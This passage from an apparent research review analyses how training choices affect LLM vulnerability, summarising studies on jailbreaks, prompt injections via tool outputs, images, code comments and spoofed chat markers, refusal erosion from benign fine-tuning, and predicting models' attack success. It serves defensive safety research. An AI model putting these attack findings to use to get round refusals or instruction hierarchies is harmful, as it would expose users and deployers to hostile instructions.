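Testing one model from each of two recipes can give the wrong answer about which recipe produces safer models. Chang and colleagues tried every such comparison and checked the order against the averages of all six models per recipe. The single models gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time (interval 17.6% to 29.3%), and still did so 14.8% of the time when the six-model averages differed by at least two points.

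To estimate a recipe's average success rate from n runs, each post-trained m times, the standard error is

√(σ_run²/n + σ_post²/(nm))

where σ_run and σ_post are the standard deviations between runs and between post-training orders. For a single model, this is 3.44 points on the judge's scale. Three runs with one post-training each reduce it to 3.44/√3 = 1.99 points.

The standard error for one model is almost as large as the standard deviation between recipes, 3.5 points, which explains why so many comparisons go wrong. If both the true differences and the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected share of wrong orders is

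arctan(standard error/standard deviation between recipes)/π

With one model per recipe, this gives 25%, close to the observed 23.4%. With three runs per recipe, it gives about 16%, which is a clear improvement but not enough to settle close comparisons. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 12 runs.

Repeating only the post-training takes much less compute but reduces the standard error less. One pretraining run took about 745 hours of processor time on H200 chips, and one round of post-training took about 30. Post-training the same pretraining run four times reduces the standard error to 2.93 points, compared with 2.43 for two separate pretraining runs, because only additional pretraining runs shrink the first term of the formula.

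### What follows for public models

Developers usually release one checkpoint for each data recipe and size, so no statistical adjustment in a regression over such models can separate the effect of the data from chance differences between training runs. If two developers' models break on different prompts, the training runs may explain some of the difference. In Chang and colleagues' set, two models with different data were less correlated than two models from the same run, and 84% of that drop appeared when the run changed, even with the same data.

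Adding more fine-tunes of the same base models doesn't help separate the effects of pretraining data from those of the individual training run, because the fine-tunes all share the same few pretraining runs. A base-model label covers everything that happened in that model's run, including chance.

The problem is less serious for a measurable property of the data, such as the share of filtered text. Chance differences between runs are unrelated to such a property, so they make its estimated slope less precise but don't bias it. They also limit how much any description of the data can explain. With variance shares like those in the first row of the table, a regression that captured the data perfectly would explain only about half of the spread. An analyst who found 50% might keep looking for another property of the data when none is missing.

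Extra training runs are better used on new recipes when testing a general claim about filtering, and on repeats when judging a particular recipe. With 36 runs, a researcher could train 36 recipes once each, half of them with filtered data, and have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.6 points. Training 12 recipes three times each would raise the smallest difference detectable at that rate to about 6.5 points, because there would be fewer recipes to compare.

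Two conditions limit how far Chang and colleagues' findings apply to public models. First, their largest models had 1 billion parameters. Models from the same run correlated more strongly than models from different runs, by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, but this range of sizes is too narrow to predict what happens in much larger models. Second, the training run mattered most only when post-training was identical. When the researchers replaced the safety examples in the post-training data, models from the same run correlated at 0.558 across the two versions, compared with 0.811 for different runs with the same safety training.

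### Changing the pretraining data on purpose

Several teams have changed pretraining data to make models safer, and found larger effects than the differences among general web recipes. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures. Before any post-training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the model with all the safety changes completed 11%.

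After the same safety training, all the models had similarly low attack success rates. The differences returned after a little more training on ordinary maths problems, which can weaken a model's refusals. These attacks were harmful requests from standard benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
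| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The above plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral education | 20.0% |

Also marking harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, so that the model could later avoid text associated with the tag, brought the rate to about 8%. Adding the tag only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

Maini and colleagues conclude that training only on safe text makes a model less safe, because the model never learns how to respond to harmful material. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a five-point increase, from 38.8% to 43.8%, and the comparison appears to rest on one pretraining run per mixture. In Chang and colleagues' models, variation from the run and the post-training order alone gave the difference between two single models a standard error of about 4.9 points. Maini and colleagues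 used a different test, so that figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that chance could explain the increase. Chance is much less likely to explain the total fall from 38.8% to 20.0%.

The contribution of each step is also uncertain. Adding examples of refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and adding moral education lowered it by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues describe moral education as bringing the largest gain. They added the materials in a fixed order, so a later one might have had a larger or smaller effect on its own.

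The timing of safety material in pretraining may also matter. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same safety changes, using the same data sources, at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. Starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models, especially after further harmless fine-tuning. Starting immediately worked better when the developer also steered the model toward safe answers as it generated them. A regression that records only whether a developer used safety data in pretraining would miss this difference.

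Another comparison supports adding safety material early. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models that had regular safety reflections added to their pretraining text with models that got them only in post-training. The attacker supplied the first words of the model's answer to push it toward complying. In every setting tested, this attack succeeded less often on the models pretrained on the reflections.

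Exposure to bad material can also make later correction easier. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, to the pretraining data. This made the models more toxic at first, but after their internal activations were adjusted to reduce toxicity, models trained with up to 10% of this text were less toxic than those trained on clean text. This fits Maini and colleagues' explanation of why safe text alone may not be enough, but toxicity is a different outcome from attack success, because a model can help with a harmful request in polite language.

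Filtering has a clearer benefit when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters with and without text on biology that could be misused. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on tests of the subject and equally well on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to supply the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as models with the safeguards added after pretraining that were tested for comparison.

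A model's lack of knowledge may not lower its measured attack success rate. If a filtered model agrees to a harmful request but gives a useless answer, a judge like the one in *HarmBench* still counts the attack as a success, unlike a judge that checks the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so the protection depends on what the attacker can supply.

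## What do instruction tuning and safety training change?

Post-training can make a model easier or harder to attack, depending on what the model learns. A finished chat model has learned to follow instructions, to refuse some of them, and to rank their sources when they conflict, and the label "instruction-tuned" covers all three. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates instruction following, or whether a model does what a given instruction asks, from instruction hierarchy, which determines which instruction prevails when sources of different priority disagree, such as a user and a web page.

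Jailbreaks mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, while prompt injections mostly test whether it ranks instructions by their source. An injected instruction to forward an email is a problem only because it came from a stranger's web page, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to refuse this one. Instruction tuning may make injections more effective because it teaches a model to act on commands wherever they appear, even if the same training includes refusals that protect against jailbreaks.

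Safety training can also fail against the harmful requests it is meant for. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) summarises two reasons given by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to help and to refuse, and a jailbreak can present a harmful request so that the model helps instead of refusing. The second is that safety training generalises less widely than capability. For instance, a model may learn dozens of languages in pretraining but be trained to refuse in only a few. The survey by Xu and colleagues has examples of both, with some jailbreaks exploiting a model's tendency to be helpful and others exploiting gaps such as poor handling of certain languages.

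### One effect per family

To measure what a training stage does, matched pairs again work best: the same model with and without that stage. For family i, the effect is

d_i = log-odds of success with the stage − log-odds without it

Each family supplies one d_i, and the methods used earlier for the injection's position then give the average effect and its spread, τ.

Developers often release a base model together with its tuned version, and the table collects 12 such pairs. The first five come from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which used harmful requests in several languages. The next four come from *Render Before Reading*, where an injection in a document succeeded if the model called the attacker's chosen tool. The last three come from Munir and colleagues, who used code comments containing requests for something insecure. Those attacks succeeded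 if the model's code had a weakness of at least medium severity.

| Attack | Model | Base | Tuned | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Llama 3.1 | 19.8% | 0.8% | −3.4 |
| Harmful request | Apertus | 12.2% | 0.7% | −3.0 |
| Harmful request | Qwen3.5 | 1.5% | 0.3% | −1.6 |
| Harmful request | Olmo 3 | 5.7% | 2.1% | −1.0 |
| Harmful request | Apertus v1.5 | 0.4% | 0.5% | +0.2 |
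| Injection, tool call | Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | +4.5 |
| Injection, tool call | InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | +4.0 |
| Injection, tool call | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | +1.2 |
| Injection, tool call | InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | +0.3 |
| Injection, code comment | DeepSeek-Coder | 87.7% | 85.0% | −0.2 |
| Injection, code comment | Qwen2.5 | 88.4% | 84.7% | −0.3 |
| Injection, code comment | Granite 4.0 | 92.3% | 84.1% | −0.8 |

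Tuning lowered the success rate of harmful requests in four of the five families and raised the success rate of tool-call injections in all four pairs. The Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters appears to be in both sets. Its odds of complying with a harmful request fell by a factor of five, while its odds of following an injection rose about 90-fold. The second figure is very rough because the base model's 2.4% injection success rate seems to rest on a single success. A regression that pooled both kinds of attack and used a yes-or-no variable for instruction tuning would average these opposite effects.

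The spread is also large within each kind of attack except code comments. The five changes for harmful requests average −1.8, with a standard deviation of 1.5. For tool-call injections, the pooled change is +2.4 (95% interval 0.4 to 4.4) and τ is 1.9, assuming 42 attempts per model, which the percentages imply. For code comments, the pooled change is −0.4 and τ is only 0.25.

Tool-call injections probably succeed more often after tuning partly because the model has become better at making tool calls. A base model that can't produce a proper tool call is counted as having resisted the attack. Tuning made little difference to attacks on code completion, which base models can already do. Munir and colleagues also point out that insecure code looks ordinary, so nothing about the task prompts a refusal.

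They conclude that their base and tuned models are equivalent to within ten percentage points. Attack success averaged 86.5% for the four base models and 84.5% for the six tuned ones, with a 90% interval for the difference of −5.5 to 9.5 points. But ten points is a wide margin when nearly every attack works. In the Granite pair, attack success fell by 8.1 points, which doubled the share of safe completions from 7.7% to 15.9%. Attack success also fell in every other matched pair, but the group averages obscure this because most of the models in the two groups are unrelated.

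All 12 pairs compare finished models that differ by a developer's whole post-training pipeline, so *Render Before Reading* calls its own comparison correlational. The label "base" is also unreliable. Apertus v1.5's base model refused about a third of the harmless requests that Neuwinger and colleagues had made to resemble harmful ones, so it had probably seen refusals in pretraining. Other base models hardly answer at all. Another set of harmful requests succeeded less often on Olmo's base model than on its chat version (5.5% against 7.2%), but more than half of the base model's replies ran on until they hit the length limit.

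Chat models use reserved markers to show where a user's or a tool's turn begins, and an attacker can try to imitate them. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) compared injections that contained the real markers with injections that spelled out the same characters in ordinary text. The real markers made an injection more effective in all three tuned models tested, but in none of their base versions. They raised the odds of choosing the attacker's tool over the user's by a factor of about 1.4 in Seed-OSS-36B and about 2,500 in Qwen3-1.7B.

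### One model, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is unusual because its developer, Ai2, released checkpoints from between post-training stages. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful requests, without jailbreaks.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
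|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After training on example answers with reasoning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After further examples without reasoning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final chat model | 3.9% | 9.8% |

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the chat model was trained on both rounds of examples. Nearly all of the improvement came from these examples. Preference training, which teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers, came next and raised the unsafe rate. The reinforcement learning that followed didn't bring the rate back down to 3.0% or 4.8%. A label that records only whether a model had preference training would not show that, in this case, the training partly undid earlier gains.

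Ai2 also released models that went straight from the same pretrained base to reinforcement learning, each rewarded for something different. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the model rewarded for following instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. Ai2 chose the data and objectives together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either, and the low rate for the instruction-following model doesn't prove that learning to follow instructions makes a model refuse.

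### Giving four models the same safety training

Neuwinger and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took harmful requests in English, replaced the harmful phrases with blanks, translated the templates, and filled the blanks with harmful and harmless content. They fine-tuned each model on refusals, helpful answers and general instruction data, then trained it to prefer its own better answers. The test requests came from a different source. The rates below are averages over languages other than English.

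| Model | Attack success before | After | Change in log-odds | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | −2.2 | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | −2.2 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | −2.1 | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | −0.6 | 23.2% | 6.0% |

The effects range from 1 to nearly 19 percentage points, but three of the four are almost the same in log-odds. The variance between the four models' log-odds fell from 1.17 to 0.14 once every model had the same final training. This is the most direct evidence so far that differences in safety training cause much of the spread between models, though it covers only four models, two of them from one developer.

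Some of the convergence could come from the judge's errors, since false alarms hide differences between models with very low attack success rates. Two other judges agreed with the main one on only 71% and 74% of a sample of responses to harmful requests, although they mostly confirmed that the training lowered attack success. Olmo's attack success fell, but it also refused many more harmless requests. Human reviewers accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true increase in these refusals is probably smaller than the table shows.

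The experiment also separated the effects of learning to follow instructions from those of learning to refuse. General instruction data made up about three-quarters of the training mix. When the researchers trained Apertus's base model on the safety data alone, it scored 46.8 on a test of instruction following, compared with 67.8 for the full mix. Attack success hardly changed, at 3.0% without the general data and 3.3% with it. After preference training, the rates were 0.8% and 1.5%. The general data therefore greatly improved instruction following with little loss of resistance, at least to plain requests. Jailbreaks that depend on complicated instructions might give a different result.

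The starting point made little difference either. The same two steps of training brought the attack success rate on Apertus to 1.5% from the base model, 1.3% from an intermediate checkpoint and 1.4% from the finished chat model. The paper appears to report one run per setting, and Chang and colleagues found that changing only the order of post-training examples shifts success rates, so differences this small are not evidence that one starting point is better than another.

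### How far does safety training carry across languages?

The training data covered 44 languages and the test 60, which left 16 languages that the models met only in the test.

| Model | Trained languages, before | After | Held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

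The protection carried over almost completely, so the models learned something more general than a list of refusals in particular languages. But in Hausa, a held-out language, attack success on Apertus fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. In Amharic, which the training did include, attack success rose from 5.8% to 23.1% on Olmo, although it fell from 31.8% to 1.3% on Apertus. The attacks on Olmo may have failed at first because it could barely write Amharic, and it may then have learned to answer in the language faster than it learned to refuse, but Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test this.

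Before any extra training, the gap between English and other languages depended on the model. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the original English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones, as one would expect if refusal generalises poorly from English. Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Limited generalisation is therefore a good explanation for only some models' weaknesses.

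### Teaching a model which instructions to follow

*Render Before Reading* provides the clearest controlled evidence that training models to follow instructions makes them more vulnerable to injections. Models follow instructions in images less readily than instructions in text, probably because developers tune them mostly on text. The researchers turned 12,379 ordinary instructions into images and fine-tuned three models to follow them, with no attacks in the training data. Injections hidden in images then succeeded 13 to 19 points more often on all three models.

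By contrast, training a model on which instructions take priority can make it more robust to attack. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank, while an attacker kept generating new examples. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so failures fell by almost two-thirds. Unsafe behaviour on general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on those tests, so it hadn't just learned to refuse more.

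*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) compared two versions of the same fine-tuning on models of two sizes. One version used an ordinary chat format, and the other marked each block of text as either instructions to follow or content only to read. Injections in tool outputs succeeded 99.2% of the time on the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and 5.6% on the marked one. With 8 billion parameters, the rates were 52.8% and 3.1%. General ability stayed the same at the smaller size and fell by 1.4 points at the larger. The gap in attack success between the two sizes was 46 points with the ordinary format and less than three with marking, so here too the same targeted training removed most of the gap.

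A yes/no variable for whether a developer trained a model on instruction priorities is still too coarse for a regression. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA left out conflicts in which two sources give instructions for entirely different tasks. Adding examples of these conflicts improved two models on tasks they hadn't seen in training.

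Low attack success rates with a fixed set of injections can be misleading. In *Render Before Reading*, at least one of seven standard injections worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.5% of AgentDojo cases. When people and automated attackers could adapt their wording to the models, at least one injection worked in 97.6% of the banking cases they tried.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal

Customers often fine-tune a chat model on their own data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, made using five harmless datasets and three random seeds. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose by at least ten points in 84 of them.

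The type of data mattered most. In the main set of seven lightly fine-tuned models, training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs, by a median of 22 points. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly had little effect. The exception was Olmo-2-13B, where maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

The effect of instruction tuning also depended on the model. The same three instruction datasets raised compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 2.1% to between 13% and 22% on Qwen3-32B. Runs that differed only in their seed were a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26. This controlled change shows that helpfulness and safety are competing objectives, since a few minutes of helpfulness training can undo part of a model's safety training. A table of public models that listed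 both Llama and its Alpaca version as "safety-trained" would be accurate but would hide the difference in compliance between them.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether the models had forgotten what a harmful request is. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it worked almost perfectly in all 138. Just before the answer began, harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones, and the two groups kept a median of only 38% of their original separation in models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models still represented the requests as harmful but refused them less. (The classifier shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it.)

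*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation when users tried to override a customer-service model's instructions. Signs of the attack were detectable from the model's first layer, but only changes to activations in later layers affected whether it complied. The same intervention worked no better than a random one for instructions hidden in retrieved documents, so the finding may not extend to typical prompt injections.

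### Do newer versions resist better?

Comparing successive versions of a model gives weaker evidence, because much more than the safety training can change between them. In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Wei, Shang and Bai (2026) tried four jailbreaks on older and newer models, with 500 prompts for each. The table shows how the success rate changed between versions.

| Versions compared | Encoded text | Evolved templates | Fixed jailbreak prompts | Nested rewriting |
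|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 57% | 16% → 89% | 12% → 28% | 52% → 77% |
| Llama 2 70B → Llama 3.1 70B | 1% → 56% | 35% → 41% | 15% → 30% | 61% → 75% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 → v0.3 | 51% → 71% | 88% → 97% | 47% → 42% | 81% → 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4 Turbo | 83% → 71% | 39% → 44% | 30% → 15% | 95% → 52% |

The newer version was more vulnerable in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The paper describes Llama 2 as safer than Llama 3.1 under every attack, but its results for encoded text on the smaller models contradict this. The paper suggests that developers made later models refuse less so that they would be more helpful. This fits Llama 2's reputation for refusing too much, but the study did not test this explanation. *JailMeter*, described earlier, found that newer Llama models were less vulnerable, so the direction of the trend depends on which models and attacks a study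 includes.

### What does a developer's name stand for?

Most companies don't publish their safety data, so analysts often use the developer or model family as a proxy. The results in *Render Before Reading* don't clearly support this. Across ten models from six developers, the developer's name explains 81% of the variance in success rates for injections in documents. But six meaningless labels would explain 56% on average, and 81% isn't significantly higher at the 5% level.

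A model's developer is a good predictor of its vulnerability to injections for some companies and a poor one for others. Injections succeeded on 98% and 100% of attempts against two Google models and on 5% and 18% against two Anthropic models, but the rates for three OpenAI models were 0%, 14% and 75%. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was much more vulnerable than GPT-5-Nano, with GPT-5.4 in between at 12.6%. Whatever training a company's models share, it doesn't determine how well each one resists injections.

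Even if knowing a model's developer let us predict attack success perfectly, it wouldn't show which training choice was responsible, and the prediction could fail as soon as the company changed its methods. Differences between developers can also come from protections outside the model. *Render Before Reading* tested a hosted Qwen model, and the service rejected all 56 attempts that used one of the injection templates before they reached the model.

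## Can the weakness of an untested model be predicted?

If a property really explains why models differ, it should also help to predict the attack success rate of a model that was left out of the analysis. This is a stricter test than explaining variance within a sample, because a regression can fit the quirks of the models in that sample.

One version of the test leaves out each model in turn, fits the regression to the others, and predicts the missing result. The share of the squared error that the property removes is

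1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ_i)²

where y_i is model i's log-odds, ŷ_i is the prediction for it, and ȳ_i is the mean of the other models. A negative share means that guessing the mean would have worked better.

Pal's ten models of known size show how far the two measures can diverge. The shares in the middle column are not corrected for chance.

| Property | Variance explained within the sample | Error removed on left-out models |
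|---|---|---|
| Size | 77% | 74% |
| Local or hosted | 61% | 51% |
| Developer | 37% | −50% |

Size predicts the weakness of a left-out model almost as well as it fits the full set. Predictions based on the developer's name are worse than simply using the overall mean, even though the name seems to explain more than a third of the variance. Four of the six developers have only one model in the test, so the name fits those models perfectly but can't help predict them when they are left out. The Llama and Qwen models vary so much in size that the average of the other models in the same family predicts a left-out model poorly.

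The correction for chance also shows that the developer label is a poor predictor, with a score of about −41%. But the correction doesn't account for an analyst trying many properties and keeping the one that fits best. Leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result does account for this, as long as the analyst chooses the property again each time without looking at the missing model.

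Estimates about individual requests can also fail to carry over to other models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 language models. They split the models into two halves and used one half to find the 25 requests that best separated safer models from less safe ones. On AdvBench, those requests kept only 28% of their apparent power to separate the models in the other half. A statistical adjustment that discourages extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

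A useful predictor has to be more accurate than two simple guesses, the mean attack success rate of all the models tested so far and the mean for the same developer's models. If the predictor also needs some attacks on the new model, it should be more accurate than simply using the success rate of those attacks as the estimate.

### Predicting a model from its neighbours

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predicted attack success rates on a new model from a handful of probes (test prompts sent to that model). Their predictions therefore still required a little testing of the new model.

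They first sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers. Most of the prompts were the final messages of longer jailbreak conversations, and 254 were harmless controls. Three models returned too many errors, which left 79 for the prediction tests.

The method compares a new model with the others using their responses to a few randomly chosen probes. A separate program, an embedding model, turns each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two models is the root-mean-square difference between their lists for the same probes. Multidimensional scaling then places all the models on a map, here with eight dimensions, that preserves those distances as well as possible. The method predicts the new model's rate from the known rates of its neighbours on the map.

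The map records only how models respond, without any verdicts on whether an attack succeeded. Maps built from the harmless controls predicted about as well as those built from a typical harmful category, so how a model generally answers seems to help predict its weaknesses.

Helm and colleagues randomly split the 79 models 200 times, each time into 50 for fitting and 29 for testing. The map helped most when there were very few probes. They also combined its prediction with the plain success rate on the probes, using the fitting models to set the weights. The plain rate received 17% of the weight with one probe and 84% with 50. With five or more probes, this combination predicted better than the mean of the same developer's models, under both a keyword judge and a language-model judge.

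### One number for each model

The Rasch model, from educational testing, is a standard alternative to the map. It gives each AI model one number for its general weakness and each prompt one number for its difficulty, and sets the log-odds that an attack succeeds to the weakness minus the difficulty. Once the difficulties are known from earlier models, a few probes are enough to estimate a new model's weakness and predict the attack success rate on all the other prompts.

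With five probes and the keyword judge, the Rasch model's predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining it with the map and the plain success rate reduced the average error to 10.8 points. The plain rate from five independent probes would be off by about 19 points on average for a model with a true rate of 50%, so the Rasch model gave most of the improvement over the plain rate without the map. It also predicted better than the map alone with ten or more probes. The 200 splits reuse the same 79 models, so they don't show how much the combination's 1.7-point advantage over the Rasch model would vary with a different set of models.

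Removing c_ij, the term for particular combinations of model and attack, from the earlier equation for crossed designs gives the Rasch model. It therefore assumes that the same prompts are hardest to resist for every AI model. Two models that fail on the same number of probes from the same set get identical predictions, even if they failed on completely different ones. The Rasch model would make the same predictions for models B and C in the invented table at the start of this reference, although one was weak to role-play and the other to translation.

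Real attacks produce such reversals too. Fang and colleagues compared attacks that generate many candidate prompts with attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers. Generating many candidates worked better on GPT-5.1 (50.9% against 26.8%), while revising a prompt worked better on GPT-4 (71.5% against 45.0%). A single weakness score for each model cannot reproduce both results.

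Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the Rasch model on all eight of their benchmarks because some requests separate models much more sharply than others. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, avoided it for the same reason. Both groups used a version that also estimates how sharply each request separates models. This version still gives each model only one score per benchmark. Across the eight benchmarks, one underlying score explained just 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%.

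Some of that complexity is unsurprising, since the benchmarks included tests of truthfulness and of unnecessary refusals. The third score is also hard to interpret. It depends mainly on AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two that used text matching to judge responses, so it may partly reflect how the researchers measured success.

The Rasch model does well partly because Helm and colleagues test it on predicting an average over 2,622 prompts, where many differences between prompts cancel out. Predicting how an AI model will respond to one kind of attack is harder, and a low average error doesn't show that the method can do it.

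### Finding the weakest quarter

A security team may only need to know which models to examine first. Helm and colleagues also tried to identify the weakest quarter of models, meaning those with the highest attack success rates. They measured how well their method did this with the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong in the weakest quarter, and recall is the share of the weakest quarter that the method flags. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.25.

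Combining the map with the plain success rate scored 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with 50. The second score is impressive for a test with 98% fewer prompts, but it comes mostly from the probes themselves. With 50 probes, the plain success rate alone did nearly as well, and adding the map reduced the average error in the predicted rates by only 0.3 percentage points. The map made a clearer difference with five probes, where it scored 0.67 alone and the plain rate scored 0.59.

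The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the predicted rates. The average attack success rate was 51.3% with the keyword judge and 22.6% with the language-model judge. For a typical model, the two judges differed by 29 points, far more than the 10.8-point prediction error. But the models' rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.86, so a security team would focus on many of the same models with either judge.

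### Why similar models share weaknesses

Neighbours on the map might share weaknesses because they process text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) examined this with 20 open models and 33 attacks. A jailbreak transfers when a prompt that works on one model also works on another. Transfer was more common between models whose internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode a text, were similar on harmless prompts. Jailbreaks that were stronger on the first model also transferred more often.

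Transfer also depended on the type of attack. Jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* suggests that attacks in ordinary language exploit something models have in common, while ciphers depend on the peculiarities of each model. Results from a similar model should therefore predict an untested model's weakness to persona attacks better than its weakness to ciphers.

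Similar models often have similar training, so the correlation alone can't show that similarity causes transfer. The researchers tested this by training one model, the student, on another's answers to harmless requests. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safeguards. With a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three teacher-student pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked more often on the teacher after this training.

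This experiment is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of public models, though it covered only three pairs. It shows that similarity affects which jailbreaks two models share. But the teacher never changed, so its overall resistance can't have changed either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that similar models must have similar average success rates, which is what the map predicts.

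### A good forecast can leave the cause unknown

A neighbour's attack success rate can predict an untested model's rate very well without showing which training choice explains it. Two models may respond alike because they had similar pretraining data, one was trained on the other's outputs, or their developers used similar safety training. The map gives the same prediction in each case, but a developer who wanted to make a model safer would need to know the cause.

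The table of Pal's models has a simpler example. Knowing whether Pal ran a model locally or through a hosted service halves the prediction error, perhaps only because the hosted models were larger. The prediction could fail for a large model run locally.

Knowing what causes a model's weakness does not always help predict it. Chang and colleagues found that the individual training run strongly affects which jailbreaks work, but each new base model comes from a new run whose effects nobody knows in advance.

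Helm and colleagues also tested 100 copies of one small Gemma model that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. The attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. The copies all had the same size, pretraining data, training run and safety training, so these factors cannot explain the range, and the developer's average would not help predict it. With 50 probes, the method still identified the weakest quarter with a score of 0.86.

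The map is useful even when the cause is unknown. Helm and colleagues chose an example of a refusal that protected one model well and added it to the prompts of another. For 30 models, they compared examples chosen for the nearest neighbour on the map with examples chosen for another model from the same developer. According to the keyword judge, the neighbour's example lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 points and the same-developer example lowered it by 28.6. The neighbour's advantage was only 0.9 points according to the language-model judge. The defence also has a drawback, since models using the example chosen for them answered 41% of harmless prompts, down from 73%.

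### Would the predictions hold for a new family?

The random splits that Helm and colleagues used probably make prediction look easier than it would be for a new family. Five developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Qwen) supplied 50 of the 82 models. When a model from one of them is in the test set, the fitting set of 50 typically includes about five to seven others from the same developer. Three of the models are versions of GPT-4o, and predicting one of these from the other two is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the first model from an unfamiliar developer.

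The problem is common in machine learning. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) warns that random splits can give optimistic results and recommends choosing a split that suits the test's purpose. *ModelLens* (2026), which recommends models for particular tasks, holds out whole model families because random splits can't show whether it would rank a new family correctly.

The map has passed this kind of test on ordinary benchmarks. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) left out one model family at a time and predicted its models' scores. The table gives the average error in percentage points on two of their four benchmarks.

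| Method | Medical exam, 1 question | Medical exam, 64 questions | Maths, 1 question | Maths, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all models | 13.1 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Plain score on the questions | 42.9 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 3.9 |
| Rasch model | 38.4 | 3.6 | 31.1 | 3.1 |
| Map | 11.7 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| Map and Rasch combined | 11.7 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 4.2 |

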